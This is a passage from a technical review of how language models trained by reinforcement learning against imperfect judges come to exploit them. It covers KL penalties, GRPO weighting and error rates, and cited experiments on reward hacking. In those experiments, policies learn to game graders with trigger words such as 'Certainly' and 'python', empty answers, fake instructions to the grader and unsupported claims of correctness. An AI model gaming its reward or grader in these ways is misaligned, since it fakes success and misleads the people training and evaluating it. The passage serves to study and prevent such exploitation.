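Where honest work can pass, exploits make up 10% of the base model's passes, and pass/fail training keeps that share at 10% for every value of $\beta$. Under the raw score, exploits earn two more points than honest passes. With $\beta = 0.5$, this multiplies the odds of an exploit over an honest pass by $e^{2/0.5}$, or about 55, raising them from 1:9 to about 6:1. The cutoff prevents this increase because the extra points no longer count.

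Where honest work always fails, every pass is an exploit from the start, and pass/fail training leads entirely to exploits as $\beta$ approaches 0. With the raw score and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the exploits' advantage of 1.5 points multiplies their odds by $e^3$, about 20, and raises their share from 1% to 17%. But this comparison favors the raw score, because its penalty is moderate while the pass/fail penalty is nearly absent. With $\beta$ at 0.5 for both, pass/fail leaves fewer exploits (7%), and with $\beta$ near 0 both rewards lead entirely to exploits. A given $\beta$ also restrains a reward that spans ten points much less than one that spans a single point. If the developer divides the scores by 10 before training, the raw-score figures at a $\beta$ of 0.5 fall to 2.5% and 1.3%.

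A judge's average error rate would not distinguish these cases, since the judge wrongly passes 1% of the base model's outputs in both.

The harm from the cutoff on hard prompts is easier to see when honest answers vary. Suppose half of them score 4 and half score 6. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the raw score raises the better half to 98% of the honest answers, while pass/fail leaves the two halves equal at any $\beta$. The same difference appears in GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group and so mostly avoids the problem of units. Take a group of eight with one exploit at 7.5, four honest answers at 6 and three at 4:

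| Answer | GRPO weight under the raw score | GRPO weight under pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit, 7.5 | +1.70 | +2.65 |
| Honest, 6 | +0.46 | −0.38 |
| Honest, 4 | −1.19 | −0.38 |

The cutoff reinforces the exploit more strongly than the raw score does, and it discourages the better honest answers, which the raw score reinforces. If exploits are 1% of samples, 92% of groups contain none. Those groups don't change the policy under pass/fail, but under the raw score they keep moving it from answers that score 4 toward answers that score 6, which might eventually lead to honest answers that pass.

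So the cutoff protects against the judge's bias on prompts where honest work passes, but does harm on prompts where honest work fails. Finding out how often the harmful case occurs in practice requires experiments.

Methods that push harder on difficult prompts could make this worse. Matrenok and colleagues analyze *pass@k*, an objective that rewards a policy if at least one of $k$ attempts passes. They show that its ideal solution multiplies the probability of every passing output on a prompt by the same factor, so exploits keep their share of the passes. But this factor is larger on hard prompts, and smaller on easy ones, than under ordinary training. With $k = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, their equation raises a base pass rate of 50% to 61%, compared with 88% under ordinary training, and a base pass rate of 1% to 24%, compared with 7%. Matrenok and colleagues want this shift because it helps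 a policy learn problems it rarely solves. However, if all the passes on the 1% prompt are exploits, the shift makes them more than three times as frequent as they would be under ordinary training.

### Why real training departs from the ideal

All of this relies on a penalty, however small, to choose among policies that pass equally often. When $\beta$ is exactly 0, the objective doesn't distinguish between them. A policy that always repeats one passing answer has a pass rate of 1, and so does the filtered model. When honest work can pass, a policy that gives only honest passes ties with one that gives only exploits. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that once all of a policy's outputs pass, the objective provides no gradient between the alternatives. Since many developers switch the penalty off, the share of exploits may depend on the path training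 takes.

Theories differ on how training shifts probability among passing outputs. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model GRPO as a smooth flow in which all passing outputs grow by the same percentage, so their relative odds stay constant, as in the ideal. Lochab and colleagues find that the more common of two passing outputs pulls ahead, at a rate proportional to the gap between their probabilities. The results differ because the two analyses assume different rules for how an update changes probabilities. Lochab and colleagues give each output its own adjustable weight, so a passing output that is sampled more often has its weight raised more often. A real language model follows neither rule exactly, because its outputs share weights and training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones.

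How common exploits become depends heavily on the choice of rule. Honest answers to a prompt may vary widely, while an exploit may be a fixed phrase. Suppose again that the base model produces 9% honest passes and 1% exploits. The honest passes are 90 different answers with a probability of 0.1% each, the exploit is a single output, and the fails are 900 answers with a probability of 0.1% each. If every output has its own weight and training follows the exact gradient, exploits make up 99% of passes by the time the pass rate reaches 90%. If the honest passes are instead a single answer with a probability of 9%, exploits fall to 0.1% of passes. The ideal share is 10% in both cases. This calculation uses a very simple policy, but it suggests that a cutoff may fail to protect against an exploit that is more uniform than honest work.

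Sampling makes the result partly random. Lochab and colleagues trained a small policy with three passing outputs, whose probabilities they could observe exactly, and found that it concentrated on whichever one it initially preferred. When the three started with equal probability, it concentrated on an arbitrary one. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar similarly conclude from their own model that an objective that rewards all passing outputs equally does not correct random drift. If drift were the only force and it ran until a single kind of output remained, an exploit that began with 10% of the passes would be the one left in about one run in ten.

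*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds that a passing output is more likely to gain any probability if the base model already favored it, and proves that the size of the gain is proportional to the output's base probability. Proportional gains leave the relative odds unchanged, so the second result is less worrying than it may sound.

Keeping a penalty doesn't guarantee that training reaches the filtered model either. Matching that model may require coordination across a whole text that the policy's architecture can't represent, whereas repeating one passing text is easy. Dymetman argues that as $\beta$ shrinks, any advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs closeness to the base model. In one of his examples, one policy passes 93% of the time and nearly matches the filtered model, while another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability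 on a single output. From his figures, the second policy scores higher on the penalized objective once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064.

He demonstrates the effect with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that pass if the last token equals the first. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass, and the base model passes about 35% of the time. The policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it puts 97% on 0, 0, 0 alone. Other policies with the same restriction come much closer to the filtered model but pass less often.

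When Dymetman let the policy condition on both earlier tokens, it could represent the filtered model, but gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small $\beta$. Starting from a solution found with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse, so the result again depended on the optimization path. These are tiny models, and Dymetman describes the extension to real ones as a qualitative prediction. With a biased judge, a policy may therefore concentrate on a few passing outputs, which could be honest or exploits. An exploit that works on every prompt is especially easy for a policy to repeat.

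The route training takes may also explain why tripling a very small KL penalty stopped Chen and colleagues' policy from producing short, empty responses. The change should have made no visible difference to the ideal solution, because a $\beta$ of 0.001 multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1000}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.003 by $e^{333}$, and either factor eliminates the fails. The stronger penalty probably helped by slowing or redirecting the policy well before it reached any final solution.

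*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward itself and treats the KL penalty as only opposing it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes get a larger reward. Lochab and colleagues similarly add a penalty that pushes a policy toward equal probability for every passing solution, and report more varied answers on maths benchmarks. Both methods rely on the judge being right. If the judge also passes an exploit, a method that equalizes the passing outputs will make a rare exploit more likely, along with the rare legitimate answers.

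### Does training without a penalty stay near the base model?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give the best evidence that the ideal may be roughly right even without a penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, with a binary success reward and no KL penalty. They also trained models by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to copy example answers from elsewhere. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had a much smaller KL divergence from the base model and kept more of their earlier abilities.

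The cause appears to be that the policy learns from its own samples. On the science task, a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, with no negative weights on failures, gave results similar to GRPO. A method that used negative examples but learned from a fixed set of outside answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training on a binary reward converges to the always-passing policy closest to the base model. If the policy can represent any distribution, that is the filtered model. The proof treats training as repeatedly filtering the policy's outputs and refitting the policy to those that pass. It requires the refits to be exact, or their errors to add up to a finite total. Ordinary training takes small gradient steps instead, which is how a policy in Lochab and colleagues' model can drift from the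 ideal even though it can represent it. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that neural networks don't generally meet the theorem's geometric conditions.

One of their experiments suggests that training came close to the ideal but didn't reach it. A small network had to label images of digits as even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The researchers calculated the ideal, which was the perfectly accurate labelling closest to the base model, and trained another network to copy it. That network kept more of its earlier abilities than the one trained by reinforcement learning, as it would if reinforcement learning had moved further from the base model than necessary.

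Their comparison is mostly with supervised fine-tuning, and a model can move less than fine-tuning would move it and still change the odds among passing outputs. Staying near the base model also doesn't guarantee honest work. In the case where honest work can pass, the filtered model has a KL divergence of 2.30 from the base model, compared with 2.41 for a policy that keeps only the honest passes and 4.61 for one that keeps only the exploits, so a tendency to stay close would favor honest work. But in the case where honest work always fails, the nearest policy that always passes produces only exploits.

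## What do wrong verdicts do to training?

With a cutoff, the judge's bias affects training through wrong verdicts. These include *false negatives*, outputs that the judge fails and a correct grader would pass, as well as false positives. Two rates summarize these errors. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that it passes. The difference between them is *Youden's index*:

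$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that decides at random, and negative for one that passes incorrect outputs more often than correct ones.

Suppose the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is correct. Every correct output then passes with probability TPR and every incorrect output with probability FPR. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, meaning the probability that a sampled output is correct, the pass rate is

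$$p = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a) = \text{FPR} + J a.$$

Subtracting this mean from the average verdict for each kind of output gives

$$\text{correct: } \text{TPR} - p = J(1-a), \qquad \text{incorrect: } \text{FPR} - p = -Ja.$$

With a perfect judge, the two values would be $1-a$ and $-a$. The judge's errors multiply both by $J$, so the average update is $J$ times the correct gradient.

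A judge that passes 90% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones has $J = 0.7$. When half the outputs are correct, a correct output earns on average 0.35 more than the mean and an incorrect one 0.35 less. With a perfect judge, both differences would be 0.5. Each training step therefore keeps its direction but is only 70% as long, so training needs about 1.4 times as many steps to make the same progress.

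GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts, $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of judge errors, notes that this division multiplies $J$ by a further factor. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the factor, $1/\sigma$, so the average GRPO weight of a correct output exceeds that of an incorrect one by $J/\sigma$. The table uses this formula to compare the example's judge with a perfect one, and the last column adjusts for groups of eight.

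| Accuracy | Size of update relative to a perfect judge, mean subtracted only | GRPO, exact mean and deviation | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

So under GRPO this judge slows learning most on prompts that the policy nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. The slowdown is smaller with groups of eight because a perfect judge loses more of its signal to groups in which every answer gets the same verdict.

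### When errors are random

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and *systematic* if it depends on some other property of the prompt or output, such as a keyword. The scaling by $J$ holds for random errors.

Rad and colleagues work out where GRPO training leads under random errors. They sort the possible outputs for a prompt into correct and incorrect ones and treat training as a smooth flow. In its simplest form, the probability $b$ of an incorrect output changes at the rate

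$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[b(1-b)\big]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive while $b$ lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ determines the outcome. If $J$ is positive, incorrect outputs eventually disappear. If $J$ is 0, nothing changes on average, and if $J$ is negative, incorrect outputs take over. The paper's title refers to this result, in which noise affects the rate of learning but not its fate as long as $J$ stays positive. A KL penalty softens the change at $J = 0$. The error rate then settles below the base model's if $J$ is positive and above it if $J$ is negative.

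To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the true verdicts at random, used groups of eight with no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
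| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

With error rates matching the example above, training gained 5.8 points, or 73% of the 8 points it gained with perfect verdicts. This is close to $J = 0.7$, but probably partly by luck, since accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line. The change in direction at $J = 0$ is clear, although the collapse at $J = -0.1$ is much larger than such a small negative value would suggest. One possible reason is that outputs cut off at the length limit automatically received 0, which would have added false negatives and lowered $J$. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy verdicts would have caught up, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on final accuracy.

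The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their theoretical result that late in training, when almost every output is correct, errors disappear faster if the judge makes no false negatives. But that result seems to imply the opposite. Their formula for the size of the update explains the experiment better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, $J/\sigma$ is 2.3 times as large with only false negatives as with only false positives, and the advantage is still about 25% in groups of eight. The comparison reverses above an accuracy of 50%, so false positives may have done more damage here because the policy was usually wrong.

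In Egashira and colleagues' runs with random errors, the more harmful kind of error differed between the two models. The larger model ended at 87.4% accuracy when half of its incorrect answers passed (false positives) and at 80.0% when half of its correct answers failed (false negatives). The smaller model differed slightly in the opposite direction, with 82.2% and 84.1%. The main reason to worry more about false positives is that a policy can learn to trigger them when they are systematic.

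### How much random error can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, argue that training can tolerate some wrong verdicts. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with a fixed probability, inverted every test result for the whole group of answers. They then evaluated the trained model with correct tests.

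Without noise, Plesner and colleagues' policy reached an average reward of 0.890 on the validation problems. It stayed within one percentage point of this at every noise rate they tried up to 20%, lost about two points at 30%, and fell substantially at 40% and above. The estimates are uncertain (the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8), so the researchers don't claim a general threshold.

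The theory explains why this much noise did little harm. Inverting every verdict in a group reverses the sign of every weight in it, so if this happens with probability $q$, the average update is $1 - 2q$ times the clean one, before any clipping. At 30% noise the multiplier is 0.4. Rad and colleagues' policy lost more at similar values of $J$, probably in part because their runs stopped while accuracy was still rising. Plesner and colleagues' baseline had largely leveled off, so a policy that learned more slowly had time to catch up.

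Wrong verdicts on individual answers hurt training more than wrong verdicts on whole groups. With 10% noise, the best validation reward was 0.864 when Plesner and colleagues inverted verdicts on single answers and 0.891 when they inverted whole groups, compared with 0.900 without noise. GRPO's normalization is a likely cause. If all eight answers in a group are correct and the noise inverts every verdict, the rewards are still equal, so the group has no effect. If it inverts only one, that answer gets a weight of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, so the policy moves away from a correct answer. When each verdict has a 10% chance of being inverted, at least one of the eight is wrong in 57% of groups.

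Tolerance of wrong verdicts also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the resulting $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its training. So a positive $J$ doesn't guarantee that training succeeds, even when the errors are random.

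The optimistic result applies to errors that fall equally on correct and incorrect answers and change from one encounter to the next. Plesner and colleagues say that these controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted each test's result. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the judges differed both in how often they erred and in the kinds of errors they made.

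### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the judge errs, it is possible to adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues derive two corrections for random errors. Their *backward correction* replaces the verdict $v$ with

$$\frac{v - \text{FPR}}{J}.$$

For the judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.14 for a pass and −0.29 for a fail. Averaged over the judge's errors, this reward is exactly 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and overestimating them makes the denominator too small, which magnifies the noise.

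Their *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate, which is 0.1 in this example. It weights passing outputs by that rate, 0.1, and failing outputs by that rate minus one, −0.9. Correct outputs then have an average weight of 0 and incorrect ones an average weight of −0.7, so the policy learns by moving away from incorrect outputs. The false-negative rate is often easier to estimate than the false-positive rate. Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small language model and count how many the model accepts.

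Both corrections subtract a constant from the verdict, and the backward one also divides by a constant. Random errors leave the average direction of a REINFORCE update correct, and neither correction changes it. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO's normalization would cancel any such adjustment to the reward, so they put the corrected weights directly into the update. The benefits may therefore come from better step sizes and less noise.

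Correcting for wrong verdicts improved accuracy in two reported experiments. With a rule-based checker that wrongly rejects some answers, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.1% on six maths benchmarks without correction and 43.1% with the forward correction. In the second experiment, the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, which breaks the assumption of random errors. Uncorrected training reduced a smaller model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. However, the false-positive rate was 20% for every format, so the experiment doesn't test a judge that reliably passes answers containing a particular feature.

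### Why an average error rate misleads

A judge with a formatting bias wrongly passes some kinds of output far more often than others, which its average false-positive rate doesn't show. Suppose again that the judge passes 90% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones, and that the policy starts at 50% accuracy. This time, all the false positives come from one exploit, which makes up 10% of outputs and always passes. The other incorrect outputs, 40% of the total, always fail. The average rates are unchanged, so $J$ is still 0.7, but the exploit passes more often than correct outputs do.

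In a simplified model with an arbitrary unit of time, the share of each kind of output grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to that kind's pass rate minus the overall pass rate.

| Time | Correct | Exploit | Other incorrect | Pass rate | $J$ | Correct, if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 55% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 3.6 | 76% | 22% | 2% | 90% | 0.0 | 92% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 94% | −0.1 | 99.9% |
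| 20 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 96% | −0.1 | 100% |

Accuracy rises at first, because both correct outputs and exploits replace the outputs that fail. It peaks when the false-positive rate reaches 90%, where $J$ reaches 0, and then falls while the pass rate continues to rise. The sign of $J$ therefore shows whether accuracy is rising or falling at any moment, but its initial value doesn't predict the final accuracy, because training changes the mix of incorrect outputs and so changes the false-positive rate. Rad and colleagues allow for such changes but kept the rates fixed in their experiments.

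Small changes to the example produce very different results. If the judge passed every correct output, correct work and exploits would pass equally often, and accuracy would level off at 83%. If the exploit passed only half the time, training would favor correct work and the exploit would disappear.

A judge's error rate can also change when no model is trained against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without access to reference answers that rejected 68% of incorrect answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones, so its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83%.

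### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on a task where they could always compute the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, using a variant of GRPO, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy. The researchers added specific mistakes to a perfect checker and compared the results.

| Error in the checker | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy | Course of training |
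|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | steady improvement |
| Passes a random 50% of incorrect answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Fails a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
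| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid whatever made the checker reject their answers. In an extreme case, the checker failed every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both models' accuracy recovered. But a model can't avoid rejection if the checker rejects every answer to a particular kind of question.

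Systematic false positives were more harmful. When near misses passed, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, so the reward did little to make the policy more precise. The researchers then halved the range of acceptable errors by allowing them on only one side of the correct number. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but worsened the results, especially for OLMo, perhaps because the checker now pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

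The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behavior. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote code it couldn't run for the calculation and made up the output. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average weight that outputs containing it would receive from a perfect checker. They repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. When they rewarded "to the result", which appeared in 12.1% of the base model's outputs and had a conditional advantage of 0.27, accuracy plateaued at 68%. Rewarding "reason step by", which was about as common but had a conditional advantage of −0.13, reduced accuracy to 2%.

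The harm also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. When "python" earned a false pass 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger and training was nearly normal. This fits the simplified model above, in which an exploit persists only if it passes at least as often as correct work.

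Using the perfect checker once every ten steps largely fixed the plateaus but only slowed the collapse. Preventing the collapse took a perfect check every other step. Even with these checks, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but only partly in a model already trained to follow instructions. That model never wrote "python", so the flaw did no harm, but accepting near misses usually caused a collapse instead of a plateau. All of these results come from one arithmetic task and flaws that the researchers chose, so they show what systematic errors can do but don't measure how often ordinary judges cause such damage.

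### A test suite with natural errors

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studies naturally occurring errors. MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some incorrect programs pass them every time. An extended version adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems, rewarding it with either the original tests or the additional ones and keeping everything else the same. Each suite had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang *preregistered* the main comparison, fixing the hypothesis and analysis before collecting the data.

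The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. Zhang then scored the policies on 292 held-out problems using the additional tests. The policies trained on those tests did 0.20 points better, and the upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5. The false positives therefore inflated the reward but did little measurable damage to average performance.

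This is only partly reassuring, because training on either suite raised accuracy on held-out MBPP problems by just 2.3 to 2.9 points, which left little improvement for the errors to undo. An exploratory analysis of the held-out problems with weak tests found a larger loss of 1.60 points, but that result depended on a few problems, and the difference reversed in a second family of models.

Failing the additional tests doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because those tests have defects too. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in which the original tests rewarded a program that failed the additional ones. About 48% of the programs had real bugs, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The rest failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or resource limits. This analysis was also exploratory, but it suggests that around half of the apparently undeserved reward went to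 incorrect code.

The share of reward that went to false positives didn't grow over the 400 steps. Zhang also found most of the characteristic wrong outputs in samples from the untrained models, which suggests that the tests were rewarding mistakes the models already made, and that the policy wasn't learning new ones. Runs of 800 steps in two other model families showed no growth either, although a moderate increase in one family could easily have gone undetected.

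The original tests pass nearly all correct programs, so a correct program and a wrong one that passes usually earn the same reward. This resembles the tie in the simplified model, where training stops removing the exploit but doesn't favor it over correct work. Zhang's false positives were also different mistakes on different problems, and all 55 programs in the largest group of confirmed bugs were distinct. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is of little use on the next, whereas "Certainly" and "python" worked on every problem, so each reward reinforced the same habit.

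## Which of the judge's errors does a policy come to exploit?

A flaw in the judge affects training only if the policy produces outputs that trigger it, which is why rewarding the word "python" did no harm to a model that never wrote it.

A pass/fail reward also gives no credit for coming closer to an exploit. Suppose an empty answer passes only if it has a heading, a summary and a claim to be correct. An answer with two of these features earns 0, the same as an answer with none, whereas a graded score might reward each feature as the policy added it. The policy therefore has to produce a complete, passing version by chance before training can make it more common. (An incomplete version may still pass on a few prompts where the judge is more lenient, which can serve as a stepping stone.)

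### Exposure

How fast an exploit earns reward depends on how often the policy produces it and how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two in a number they call *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{acceptance rate},$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs per training step. Exposure is the number of passes the exploit should earn per step at the start of training. The acceptance rate here is the judge's false-positive rate for that one exploit.

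Suppose a policy generates 256 outputs per step. One exploit appears in 4% of them and passes 30% of the time, so it earns about 3.1 passes per step. Another appears in 0.3% and passes 90% of the time, so it earns about 0.7. The first earns over four times as much reward, although someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second. Lyu and colleagues predicted that a policy would first exploit whichever pattern had the highest exposure.

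### An experiment with planted exploits

To test this, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5-billion-parameter policy to produce 14 known exploits some of the time. These included empty symbols, gibberish, fake instructions to the grader and unsupported claims that the answer was correct. Each exploit replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so that each exploit appeared at all three shares. This let them vary propensity separately from the acceptance rate.

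Before reinforcement learning, the researchers tried each exploit on 471 maths problems with each of seven judges, and measured how often the policy used it (its propensity) in 4,000 samples. They then ran GRPO with the judge's verdict as the only reward. They counted an exploit as having taken hold when the share of test outputs that used it and passed despite being wrong rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

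The policy exploited the judge's errors in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the first exploit to take hold in those runs and in two smaller sets.

| Measure | Main runs with exploitation | Runs with only two planted exploits | Runs with one exploit blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
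| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the winning exploit had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity. The runs with two planted exploits tested these two factors more directly. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that one exploit was more common and the judge accepted the other more often, and they recorded their predictions before training. In one pair, the judge accepted a claim of authority 61% of the time and an unsupported claim of proof 90% of the time, but the policy produced the claim of authority about four to six times as often, and that exploit took hold first. In another pair, the less common exploit won, and the judge accepted it three times as often as the other.

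In the runs with a blocked exploit, a rule rejected one pattern and left the judge otherwise unchanged. Two of these runs blocked the exploit that had become dominant before. Another exploit then became dominant, only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. Fixing a single flaw therefore delayed exploitation only briefly when the policy was already producing other exploits.

The acceptance rate alone was much better at identifying which exploits would never take hold. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, Lyu and colleagues compared exploits that took hold with those that didn't. The successful exploit had higher exposure in 97% of comparisons, a higher acceptance rate in 94% and higher propensity in 85%. An exploit that the judge almost never accepts has little chance whatever its propensity, so testing the judge rules out many candidates, but it is less useful for choosing among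 the rest.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. The time to onset was almost inversely proportional to exposure, and the fitted curve gives about 140 steps at an exposure of 2 and 70 steps at an exposure of 4. One explanation is that an exploit takes hold after collecting a roughly fixed number of passes, though in the main runs that number varied more than threefold, from 234 to 804. The exploits in the two-exploit runs all took hold within the predicted window but earlier than its center, because they spread faster once training began.

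On hard problems, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 planted runs whose highest exposure was at least 1.92, and in none of the eight below that level. Staying below 1.92 isn't necessarily safe, because the runs lasted only 300 steps. Extending the fitted curve to an exposure of 0.5 puts the start of exploitation at about step 570.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues trained on either hard or easy problems. The original policy solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set. In seven pairs, exploitation appeared only in the run on hard problems, and in no pair did it appear only in the run on easy problems.

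The judges accepted exploits equally often on both sets, at 14.7%, so the hard problems didn't make them more lenient. But a pass was worth more on the hard problems because fewer answers passed. If a share $q$ of a group of eight passes, GRPO gives each pass a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

(The 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the uncorrected one.) Early in training, the vulnerable judges passed 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. A pass therefore had a weight of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, a ratio of about 2.6. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would still give a pass about twice as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones.

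The size of the weight is only part of the explanation, because the policy also samples versions of the exploit that fail, and GRPO discourages those. For an exploit that the judge accepts with probability $a$, the average weight is proportional to

$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

This value is positive only if the judge accepts the exploit more often than it accepts the average answer in the group. An exploit that passes half the time has a value of +0.75 on problems where 20% of answers pass, and −0.29 on problems where 64% pass. On the easier problems, it becomes less common because honest answers pass more often. This is why some exploits with an exposure as high as 9.4 never took hold on Lyu and colleagues' easy problems.

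It also explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked exploit. Exposure favored an exploit that the judge accepted 30% of the time, only slightly more than the 26% it accepted across all of the policy's outputs. That advantage was too small for the exploit to become common.

The result supports the concern from the two worked cases that a cutoff gives the least protection where honest work rarely passes. It also suggests that improving the policy's honest work before training, or removing problems it can barely solve, might keep exploits from growing. Lyu and colleagues didn't test either measure, and their hard and easy sets differed in their mix of sources as well as in difficulty.

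### How one exploit replaces another

The average acceptance rate rises as an exploit spreads, which makes it harder for other exploits to grow. In one of Lyu and colleagues' pairs, the judge accepted an empty symbol 69% of the time and a reasoning opener (a phrase that introduces a solution without giving one) 86% of the time. Both exploits had an advantage at the start of training, when the judge accepted only about 22% of the policy's outputs. The empty symbol was about four times as common as the reasoning opener and spread first.

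Once nearly every output was an empty symbol, the average acceptance rate would have been close to 69%. The symbol then had almost no advantage over the average, but the reasoning opener still had one. In the two runs with this pair, the opener took hold 10 and 130 steps later, and it had replaced the symbol by step 300. Its exposure before training was below 1.5 in both runs, so it would have seemed to pose little risk.

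All six runs in which a further exploit took hold followed this pattern, and the later exploit always had the higher acceptance rate. So exposure predicts which exploit comes first, while the acceptance rate matters more afterward. The policy must also keep producing the later exploit long enough for it to take over. In one run, the exploit with the higher acceptance rate disappeared from the policy's outputs before this could happen, and the first exploit remained.

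### A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

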